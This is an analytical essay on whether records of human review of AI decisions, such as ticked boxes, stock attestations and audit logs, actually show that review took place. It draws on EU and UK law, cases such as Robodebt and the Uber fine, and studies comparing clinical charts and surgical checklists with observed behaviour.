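# When Required Records of Human Review of AI Decisions Become Box-Ticking

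## What a record of human review is meant to prove

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check what an AI system recommends before the result takes effect on somebody. Governments, banks, employers, hospitals and insurers all use it, often because a law or an internal policy requires it. The organisation usually also keeps a review record to show that a person did the checking. This record can be a signature, a ticked box, a standard sentence, a written reason or a line in a log file. An inspector, a judge or the person who lost out usually reads it long after the review, with no other way to see what the reviewer did.

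In an invented case, a city council uses an AI system to screen claims for housing support. The system compares a claimant's declared income with payroll data, finds a gap of 900 euros in March, and recommends refusal. A council officer sees the recommendation and ticks a box beside the words "I have reviewed this case and agree with the recommendation". The council's software stores that sentence, the officer's name and the time, 10:42, and the claimant gets a refusal that afternoon. A payslip included in the claim shows that the extra 900 euros was a one-off payment for unused holiday, which the council's rules leave out of income.

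The officer's sentence is an attestation, a signed statement that the signer did something. It is meant to show whether the officer looked at the payslip and whether doing so could have changed the decision.

### One tick, four possible inferences

A reader of the file may take the attestation to show that a person, as well as the software, took part before the refusal went out. The reader may also infer that the officer opened the evidence. A more generous reader infers that the officer examined it and formed a view that could have differed from the AI's. Many readers will also assume that the claimant would have got the money if the officer had disagreed.

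The tick is decent evidence of presence, since the software requires someone's login to produce it. It is poor evidence of access, for which the council would do better to check the audit log, the system's automatic record of who opened, edited or signed what, and when. Someone can open a payslip without reading it, but if the log shows that nobody ever opened it, that is enough to show that the reviewer did not access it.

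Judgment is harder to prove, because people can have all the evidence and still be swayed by the machine's answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested category alongside. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. All of them were present and had the image to look at, but nobody could tell from an access log how much the suggestion had influenced their reading.

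A reviewer can lack power even when presence, access and judgment are all in order. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the category (an override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the AI's output). In practice, according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. An adviser in one of those offices might have studied a file closely, concluded that the category was wrong, and confirmed it anyway. The adviser's signature is poor evidence of whether this happened. Better evidence is found outside the case file and consists, according to IAPP's practitioners' article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs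 will miss*, of a named reviewer, a decision authority, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalating. The article does not count the organisational chart that companies tend to produce instead as an oversight control.

How much the tick shows also depends on where the software places the person in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom the process cannot produce a decision, from a person who acts as a switch, who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. The council officer is a gate because the letter cannot go out without the tick. Suppose the council had instead given the officer ten minutes to object before the letter went out automatically. An officer who read everything and agreed would then leave no record, and neither would an officer who was away. Baum and Laux insist that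 such watchful non-intervention is a large part of good oversight, but it is also the hardest part to document.

### False records and empty records

A review record is false if the review did not happen. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and often issued debt notices based on discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritised volume over accuracy. Marking such a notice as validated would create a false record.

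A record fails in a different way when it is empty, meaning that the review happened but the record would read the same if it had not. Suppose the housing officer had opened the payslip, checked it against the rules and thought for ten minutes. The file would still say "I have reviewed this case and agree with the recommendation". A colleague who spent four seconds on the case would leave the same sentence, so the officer's statement, though true, is little evidence of a careful review.

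False records and empty ones call for different remedies. An organisation can punish people for false records, and the threat may well make some of them review more carefully. Punishment does not fix an empty record, because the fault lies in the form. Vaguer wording also makes false attestations harder to catch, because "I have reviewed this case" is arguably true of an officer who glanced at the summary line. A lawyer who words an attestation to protect its signers is therefore likely to produce an empty one.

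Evidence that a person reviewed a case would come mostly from details in the record that nobody could have written without looking at that case. Even a short entry can provide this evidence, such as "March payroll figure includes holiday pay, see payslip; excluded under the income rules; recommendation rejected."

### How much a record should change a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record indicates that review took place. It is the share of reviewed cases that have the record, divided by the share of unreviewed cases that have it. A ratio of 1 means that the record carries no information about whether review took place. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the record should raise a reader's belief that it did.

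The rule for updating is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the record equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an auditor believes, before opening any files, that officers properly review 70% of cases. That is odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. The office's standard statement appears in 99% of the cases that officers review and 97% of those they do not, because the software inserts it for anyone who presses the button. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.97, or about 1.02. Finding the statement in a file therefore raises the odds to 2.38, and the auditor's belief that the case was reviewed rises from 70% to about 70.4%.

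Now suppose that the office also asks for a sentence on the evidence, and that a sentence with real case-specific content turns up in 80% of reviewed cases and 10% of unreviewed ones. The ratio is 8, the odds become 18.7, and the belief rises to about 95%. With the same invented figures, 1,000 cases come out like this:

| Record | Reviewed cases (700) | Unreviewed cases (300) | Chance that a case in this row had a review |
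|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statement present | 693 | 291 | 70.4% |
| Standard statement missing | 7 | 9 | 43.8% |
| Case-specific entry present | 560 | 30 | 94.9% |
| Case-specific entry missing | 140 | 270 | 34.1% |

A missing standard statement is more informative than a present one, but only 16 of 1,000 cases lack the statement, so an auditor who looks for missing statements will find very little and may conclude that all is well. Missing case-specific entries are common, occurring in 410 cases. They should worry the auditor, but they don't prove that a review was improper, because in 140 of those cases the officer reviewed the case properly but didn't write much.

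The ratio also depends on what the reader wants to infer from the tick. It may be very high for inferring that a person was present, since a tick hardly ever appears without someone logged in, but only 1.02 for inferring that the person exercised judgment. Defenders and critics of a sign-off system are sometimes both right because they are drawing different inferences.

The ratio can also change. The 10% in the example is low because inventing a specific sentence takes effort. If officers get a tool that drafts such sentences from the file, and the share among unreviewed cases rises to 70%, the ratio drops to about 1.14 and the auditor's belief moves only from 70% to 73%, though the entries look as specific as before. To find the percentages in a real office, somebody has to establish by other means which cases were reviewed, for instance by planting known mistakes among the real cases or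 by studying how often reviewers override the AI.

### What the EU and UK rules require

General laws on AI and personal data say much more about making human review possible, or making it real, than about recording it. (US laws on health insurance are narrower, and put a physician between an algorithm and a denial.)

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for sifting CVs. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission took the position that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises this as there being no human-in-the-loop exemption.

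For high-risk systems, *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design and supply it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires the overseer to write down what they looked at or why they agreed.

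*Article 12*, again in the European Commission's text, sets a duty to record what the machine does. High-risk systems must be technically able to log events automatically, so that others can trace how the system functioned, spot risks and monitor it after sale. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 mentions human verification only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify them. EU or national law may exempt police, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person check where it would be disproportionate. Even where the check applies, a name in the log shows little more than that the person was present.

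On a plain reading, then, the council in the example could meet its logging duties without recording any of the officer's reasoning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors fall short of Article 12 itself when people and AI work together, because many serious failures lie in how people delegate, oversee and correct. It proposes that logs should also capture oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision. That is a reasonable view of what traceability needs, but Article 12 does not spell it out, and a deployer with a minimal log could quote the text in its defence. Official guidance may narrow the gap, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) promise further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers.

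None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, those on the Act's list of sensitive uses, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

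Until then, the enforceable EU law is an older one, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros under that article and Article 13, which covers informing people, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026); Uber said it would appeal. The authority's deputy chair, Monique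 Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives the review record a legal value of its own. If a person took part, a company can argue that the article does not apply, and a tick on every file is the easiest way to show that someone did. Baum and Laux think the wording invites this. On its face, the test in Article 22 is whether a human was present in the chain of decision, which a perfunctory check can satisfy, whereas the test in Article 14 of the AI Act is whether the human oversaw the system effectively. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in the SCHUFA case, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A human at the last step therefore does not always take a process outside Article 22.

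The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, offers a stricter definition, though it says this is not a legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when a person takes an active part and makes the system's decisions better, instead of being there as a formality or a symbol. It is effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The EDPS adds that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were running on its own. Establishing whether a reviewer improves decisions requires comparing many decisions with what the system would have done alone, so even a thoughtful entry in a single file cannot prove that oversight was meaningful in this sense.

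The United Kingdom has put the word "meaningful" into statute, so a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The test is part of new Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as one from prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains what meaningful involvement requires. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. These conditions apply to every decision about a person.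 Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions then have no meaningful human involvement.

The same guidance says organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved, so a bare statement that someone was involved is not enough. But the ICO writes "should" here and "must" elsewhere, and it gives no model of a sufficient record. Its audit advice, *Human review*, goes further, saying that organisations should log each override with the reasons for it, and reviewers' decisions with the considerations behind them. The second instruction matters because a log of overrides alone leaves out the cases where the reviewer agreed, which is where rubber-stamping would be found.

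British practice seems to lag behind. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance is a consultation draft that will feed into a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

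These texts all emphasise the reviewer's power and competence, which an organisation can arrange in advance. Only the ICO's drafts ask for any sign of judgment in the individual case. Neither the drafts nor the AI Act articles require a log of whether the reviewer opened the evidence, although of the four inferences this is probably the easiest for software to document.

### Whether the requirement does harm

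A record that proves little can still do harm, according to the researcher Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes as a starting point. Green argues that these policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. There is no empirical evidence that adding a human brings improvement, yet the human's presence appears to satisfy legal and philosophical principles. An agency can therefore adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the reviewer, and avoid answering for the harm, so the policy helps to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

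The claim about evidence has some support. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse overall than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. The survey also found gains where the AI was not the stronger of the two. The housing officer could therefore still help, by recognising holiday pay in what the system flags only as a discrepancy. The survey is a reason not to assume that a reviewer helps, but it is far from showing that reviewers never do.

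Green's claim about legitimacy is stronger because it has a plausible mechanism. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less carefully when they expect human checks to catch its errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to notice bad recommendations, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. Review records can make this worse. To a manager, 10,000 signed attestations can look like 10,000 successful tests of the system, but at a ratio of 1.02 they are barely evidence that anyone looked.

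The best reply to Green is that a record has uses other than proving deliberation. One is assigning responsibility. The housing file names an officer, and a supervisor or a court can ask that officer what happened at 10:42. But this use can go wrong in the way Green fears if the council stops its inquiry once it has a name. It is then easy to blame an officer who had forty seconds per case, and whose manager frowned on overrides, for a decision that the council's own arrangements produced.

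A record can also help someone to appeal. A claimant has nothing to argue with if the record shows only that an officer reviewed the case and agreed, but if it shows that the council counted 900 euros of March income, the claimant can send in the payslip again with a note. For an appeal, the content of the record matters more than the reviewer's state of mind, because a wrong reason stated plainly is more useful to the appellant than a sound judgment that nobody wrote down.

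Records can also expose failure later, even when each one reveals little on its own. If the council's files show one officer approving 300 refusals in an hour, the timestamps together show that the officer could not have reviewed them properly. A signature for a review that did not happen is evidence against the signer, and many such signatures are evidence against the organisation. This only works if somebody eventually looks and the records still exist. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in 2026 for conduct that went back to 2018. A deployer that kept its logs for only the AI Act's minimum of six months would have had none from those years to show an investigator or use in its own defence.

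These uses justify asking for records, but they do not answer Green's central complaint, which is about organisations that offer the record as a reason to trust the system. A council can keep every attestation for use in appeals and inquiries and still give the attestations no weight when it decides whether the software is fit to use.

### Why clinical charts are a useful comparison

How often real review records are false or empty can be measured, and medical researchers have measured something very similar in clinical charts for years. A clinical chart is the file a hospital or practice keeps on one patient. It holds notes of each visit, test results, orders for drugs and procedures, and the signatures of the clinicians responsible. Other clinicians use it to decide what to do next. Insurers, regulators and courts use it to decide whether a clinician did what the bill or the law required.

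The resemblance comes from that second group of readers. Clinicians have to sign statements that they examined a patient, supervised a trainee or went through a list of symptoms. They are short of time, each statement takes some of it, and their charting software offers ready-made text. Electronic charts also keep audit logs, and observers have occasionally been in the room, so researchers have been able to compare the chart with what the clinician did. Few offices that review AI decisions have anyone making that comparison.

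The analogy's main limit is that clinicians write about their own work. They normally have to meet the patient, ask questions and decide on a treatment before they can write a note. An AI reviewer certifies that they checked work a machine had already finished. Nothing else in the process depends on that check, and the refusal letter is the same whether or not it happened. Readers therefore start with different levels of confidence that the recorded work was done. If 98% of clinicians who sign a visit note really saw the patient (an invented figure), an attestation with a ratio of 1.02 leaves the reader at 98%, and it matters little that the attestation adds almost no evidence. A reader of the housing file has no such high figure to start from.

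Charts also have critical readers. The next doctor on the ward may notice that a note describes a normal left foot on a patient who has no left foot, whereas a refused claim may have no second reader unless the claimant appeals. However, a chart has to serve care, billing and legal defence, which gives clinicians reasons to add text that they would not have with a single-purpose review form.

So the share of chart entries describing examinations that never took place gives no estimate of how many housing officers skipped the payslip. But the explanation for those entries can carry over. People may sign for work they haven't done when someone requires the text, software lets them produce it with almost no effort, and the work itself still takes ten minutes.

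## Pre-written statements and ticked boxes

In American teaching hospitals, a resident, a qualified doctor still training in a speciality, examines the patient and writes the note. The supervising doctor, or teaching physician, then routinely adds a sentence such as "I saw and evaluated the patient" and signs it. This attestation resembles human review of an AI decision more closely than most other entries in a patient's chart do, because the signer vouches for their own part in a judgment that someone else has already written up.

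### From a payer's demand to a stock sentence

Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people, pays hospitals part of the cost of training residents, including some of the teaching physicians' salaries. It pays a separate fee when a teaching physician treats a patient in person or personally supervises a resident who does. If a hospital bills that fee for a patient whom only the resident saw, Medicare may pay twice for the same work. GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes this as a longstanding concern. GAO had found that 67% of the claims it examined in 1971 and 49% of those it examined in 1986 did not adequately document the teaching physician's presence.

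At least one of the contractors that process Medicare's claims used to accept a doctor's countersignature on a resident's note as proof that the doctor had taken part in the care. But the government auditors who reviewed teaching hospitals' charts in the 1990s accepted a countersignature only if something else in the chart showed that the doctor had been with the patient. According to GAO, they reasoned that the doctor could have simply read the note later, as part of ordinary teaching.

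The audits were expensive for the hospitals. The University of Pennsylvania agreed in December 1995 to pay about $30 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and by April 1998 four institutions had settled for a total of $67.6 million. The hospitals feared the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly billed the government falsely owed three times the damages plus $5,000 to $10,000 per claim. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center estimated that its audit cost about $1.7 million, and the auditors found only $778 in billing errors.

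The auditors could judge the hospitals only on written records, so a doctor who had been at the bedside but hadn't written it down counted as absent, according to *GAO dashes hopes for PATH lawsuit relief*, a Relias Media trade newsletter's account of the GAO report. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, wanted the auditors to accept a countersignature for anything before July 1996, when a more explicit rule took effect. After that date, every note for which hospitals billed the fee needed wording that an auditor would accept.

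Compliance staff supply the wording. UTHealth's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, a page for doctors at a medical school in Houston, lists examples of "minimally acceptable" statements. In one, the doctor saw and evaluated the patient, discussed the case with the resident and agrees with the findings and plan. In another, the doctor agrees with the resident's note except that the heart murmur is louder, so orders an ultrasound of the heart. Both statements pass, even though the first would fit any patient and the second would fit very few. The page gives their purpose as "revenue protection" at the least and, at the extreme, protection from allegations of fraud.

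UBMD's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2025), training slides from a physicians' group in Buffalo, New York, also lists wordings that fail, including "Agree with the above" and "Patient seen and evaluated". An electronic signature alone is not enough either. UBMD recommends that the doctor instead state, in the first person, that they saw and evaluated the patient, went through the history, examination and plan with the resident, and agree. One advantage over the rejected wordings is that this statement records who did what, so an investigator has someone to question. But a doctor can write it without looking at the patient any more than the rejected wordings require.

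UBMD then put its recommended sentence for office visits into the charting software as a macro, which is pre-written text that a doctor inserts with a click or a short code. The macro works whether or not the doctor was with the patient. Leaving the sentence out means certain loss of the fee, while inserting it falsely brings trouble only if someone can later establish where the doctor was.

In 2024 Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee announced new attestation wording to match Medicare's updated guidelines. Until 5 March, its teaching physicians attested that they had seen and evaluated the patient, discussed the care with the resident, and agreed with the findings and plan. From 6 March, they attested that they had been "present during the performance of the key portions of the service" and had discussed the details of the case. The new wording doesn't mention the teaching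 physician evaluating the patient or agreeing with the findings. Presumably the doctors' behaviour at the bedside changed little overnight, but anyone who measured supervision by searching the charts for "evaluated" would have found a sudden drop.

### Medicare's rule on macros

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, recognised the problem with macros fairly early. Its *Teaching Physician Services* (2006) added documentation requirements for electronic records. The current requirements, in *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024), allow a physician to use a macro if the physician personally adds it in a password-protected system. The note must also describe the services that this patient received on that date. If both the physician and the resident use only macros, the documentation is insufficient.

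*Teaching Physicians*, guidance from the Medicare contractor Palmetto GBA, gives a fuller version of the rule, which requires "either the resident or the teaching physician" to provide customised information in addition to the macro. A chart therefore passes if the resident writes a detailed note and the teaching physician adds only the macro's stock sentence. The rule gives Medicare some assurance that somebody looked at the patient, but that person need not be the teaching physician whose fee is in question.

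A similar rule for AI review would do even less. In the housing office, the AI's recommendation would correspond to the resident's note. The file would already include the claimant's name, the month and the 900-euro gap before the officer opened it, so the officer could comply by adding only a macro. A rule that requires case-specific detail has to say who must supply it.

The source of the detail also matters. UBMD tells its doctors to update the macro for each visit with something unique to the patient. Its slides also quote a Medicare contractor, National Government Services, which accepts the bare statement as the minimum but encourages doctors to add clinical details. In the contractor's example, the teaching physician agrees with the resident's finding of a heart murmur and plans an ultrasound. That is better evidence than the bare statement, but a doctor could write it from the resident's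 note without seeing the patient. The UTHealth example in which the murmur has become louder is stronger evidence, because the resident's note does not contain that fact. Likewise, a housing officer who mentions the 900 euros may have read only the AI's output, but one who mentions holiday pay has probably seen the payslip.

Medicare has since relaxed the requirement in another way. Under CMS's *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019), notes by physicians, residents or nurses may show that the teaching physician was present, so the teaching physician no longer has to write the statement. The 2024 guidelines still require the physician to sign and date the entry. The change saves typing, and a nurse's note can be better evidence than the physician's own because the nurse has less to gain from the fee. But residents are hardly independent witnesses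 when they write the statement for their supervisors.

### What observers saw in the emergency department

Measuring how often stock text matches what doctors do requires watching them. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) observed nine emergency residents at two hospitals in the same training programme. They followed each resident through ten patients at each hospital, 180 in all, and compared the charts with what they had seen and heard.

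They focused on the review of systems and the physical examination, two parts of the chart that doctors often fill with automatic text. In the review of systems, the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 body systems, such as the lungs, skin or digestive tract. Both parts had grown long partly because Medicare began tying payment to documentation in 1995.

The researchers told the residents that this was a time-and-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients. They revealed the real purpose only at the end, because residents who knew it might have examined or charted more carefully than usual. Two audio recorders in each room captured the conversation. An observer, usually an undergraduate who had scored above 97% on a video test, followed the resident in and out of the room and marked each step of the examination on a form. The chart reviewers did not know what the observers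 had recorded. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers favored the residents by counting it toward as many systems as possible in the conversation and as few as possible in the chart.

Even so, the recordings confirmed only 755 (38.5%) of the 1,961 systems listed in the charts' symptom reviews. The median chart listed 14 systems, and the median conversation covered 5.

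One phrase accounted for much of the gap. In 97 of the 177 usable records, which excluded three patients who could not answer questions, the resident had written that all other systems were negative. The researchers counted this as documenting all 14 systems. Residents discussed a median of 5 systems in those 97 visits and 4 in the 80 visits where they entered every system directly, so the phrase was not a sign of a sloppier interview. It mainly increased the number of systems they documented. Removing the phrase would not have made the charts accurate, because the confirmed share rose only to 54.2% when the researchers counted just the systems that residents had entered directly.

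For the physical examination, the researchers first excluded entries that observers could not check. For example, "respirations unlabored" implies no action that an observer could see, unlike "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor put a stethoscope to the patient's chest. Of 1,701 body systems in the examination notes, 272 had only uncheckable entries. Observers confirmed 760 of the remaining 1,429, or 53.2%.

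The unsupported entries were far from random. The researchers compared the part of the body in the entry with the patient's reason for coming, and counted the documented examinations that observers had not seen:

| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
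| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Among charted examinations that matched the patient's complaint, 7 of 101 lacked support, compared with 75 of 155 among the others. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, the observer had nearly always seen the charted examinations of that region, but had not seen four out of five of the charted ear, nose or throat examinations. Berdahl and colleagues had not validated this kind of analysis beforehand and some of the groups are small, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few odd cases.

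Clinicians may find the table reassuring, since the residents did the examinations that mattered most. Readers can therefore guess which entries to trust if they know why the patient came, but not from the entries alone, because a real normal finding looks the same as an invented one.

Berdahl and colleagues could not separate the effects of templates, drop-down menus and copied text, so they could not test whether the software was to blame. They found little difference between visits with and without a scribe, an assistant who writes the note. Nearly all the visits at one hospital had a scribe and none did at the other. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries with scribes and 52.8% without. Individual residents behaved much the same at both hospitals. The sample was too small to detect modest differences.

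The study's figures come from nine residents in one programme, who cannot represent the whole profession and may chart differently from senior colleagues. Three of the original twelve participants withdrew over privacy concerns after learning the study's real purpose, and it is unknown whether their charts were worse than the others. Some errors would make the charts look less accurate than they were. For example, a student observer may have missed a subtle step in an examination, or a resident may have gone back to the patient while the observer was elsewhere. On the other hand, doctors may examine patients more thoroughly than usual when observed, which would make their charts look more accurate than they normally are.

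Berdahl and colleagues doubted that others would repeat the exercise, given the institutional barriers. Later evidence is thin and measures somewhat different things. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of 49 filmed visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript. The researchers suspect that templates were the cause, though they did not test this either. A transcript would also miss any examination a doctor carried out in silence. The reviewers still gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy.

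Weiner and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which trained actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians. It found 181 false entries and 455 findings that the physicians left out. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, another study with undercover actors, found that the odds of what it calls fictitious documentation fell by about a quarter after clinicians received feedback.

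Some chart entries are much more trustworthy. The 2009 systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes research that compared charts with recordings of the visits. Doctors noted advice about smoking in only 31% of the visits where they gave it, but in about 1% of those where they did not, so a note was about 31 times as likely when they had given the advice. Results for other entries varied widely, but this one suggests that records can be strong evidence even if they are often missing, provided that people have no reason to create them without doing the work.

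### Surgical checklists: the tick and the conversation

Ticking a box takes even less effort than using a macro, and the best evidence on what ticked boxes show comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist, which has three parts: sign-in, before anaesthesia; time-out, before the first cut; and sign-out, before the patient leaves the operating room. At each point the team should stop, say the items aloud and listen to one another. The tick only records that the team had this conversation, which is the part that might prevent a mistake.

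Haynes and colleagues published the first big test of the checklist in 2009. Researchers from the WHO and from the surgeon Atul Gawande's group at Harvard compared patients' outcomes before and after eight pilot hospitals adopted it, according to *Checking In On The Checklist*, a review of the checklist's progress by the charity Lifebox. Deaths and complications fell. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else improved at the same time, and hospitals that join a trial are likely to take the new procedure seriously.

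Ontario then made the surgical safety checklist mandatory. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 of the province's hospitals in the three months before and after its introduction. They found no effect on deaths or complications, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of cases. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, summarise the objections that the 98% was self-reported, that most hospitals had adopted the WHO's list without adapting it, that staff received written material but no formal training, and that three months was a short time. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist's effect depends on how a team behaves, not on ticking boxes.

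The null result has at least two possible explanations. Ontario's teams may have had the conversations, but with little effect because good hospitals were already checking the same things. Or the teams may have mostly ticked the boxes. The 98% figure doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it would be the same under either.

Direct observation gives some support to the second explanation, though none of it comes from the Ontario hospitals. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to 854 operations at ten hospitals that described the checklist as standard practice, and found that compliance fell short. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed it to how the hospital had introduced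 the checklist.

Møller and colleagues compared the ticks with the conversation in 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital, in a theatre where a system recorded video and sound. Staff had known about the recording for nearly a year. The hospital's version of the list has 28 items, and the circulating nurse, who moves around the room and supports the team, ticks them on a computer screen. Teams completed 89% of the items according to the electronic record, but 47% according to the video.

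| Checklist item | Said aloud at the right time (of 45) | Ticked in the record (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 | 39 |
| Which operation, at time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Known allergies | 37 | 40 |
| Problems the anaesthetist expects | 10 | 40 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Introductions of the team | 3 | 43 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |

The ticked boxes match what the team says well on items whose purpose is obvious to everyone, but diverge from it on the rest, much as in the emergency department. A tick for team introductions is almost no evidence that introductions took place. The study's agreement rate implies that the nurse ticked the box in all three operations where the team made introductions and in 40 of the 42 where it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

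Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so the 47% understates how much staff checked. Staff checked the anaesthesia machine silently, and they counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to qualify as part of sign-out. Silent or early checks do not explain every discrepancy, though. The record showed a sign-out for 42 operations and the video showed one for only 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs never happened.

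Nurses also tended to tick or skip items in groups. In 31 records the nurse had ticked nearly every sign-in item, and in the other 14 the nurse had left a group of items almost entirely unticked, mainly those belonging to the anaesthesia team. The item on heavy blood loss was ticked in all 31 of the first group and none of the second, although on video teams mentioned it in only two operations. The pattern probably reflects how different nurses filled in the screen more than what different teams discussed.

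Forms with gaps may be the more informative ones. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the checklist form in 93% of charts, but only 22% had every item ticked. It cites research by van Klei and colleagues, who found that the odds of death around the time of surgery were less than half as high when the form was complete (an odds ratio of 0.44), and no lower when it was incomplete (1.09). A reader in those hospitals could therefore learn something from a fully ticked form, but the checklist itself may not have saved the patients. Teams have less time for forms when a patient is dying, and a careful team may both finish its paperwork and operate well.

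Whether teams in a given hospital have the conversation depends partly on what they think it is for. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, a synthesis of earlier studies, found that many physicians thought the checklist redundant because they believed they were already doing what it required. Studies that followed hospitals over time found that completion slipped. There were also gains, such as better use of antibiotics and of measures against blood clots. Adding procedure doesn't always make people careless. *No signs of check-list fatigue*, a study at three Swiss hospitals, found that the time-out before the first cut improved after teams added a second short briefing during the operation.

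### A tick beside "human reviewed AI output"

One should expect a completion rate near 100% for such a tick whether or not anyone reviews anything. The Ontario hospitals reported 98%, and the Copenhagen nurses ticked team introductions in 96% of operations, although the introductions almost never took place. An organisation that reports such a rate to its board or regulator has shown that its software works, but not that anyone reviewed the AI's decisions.

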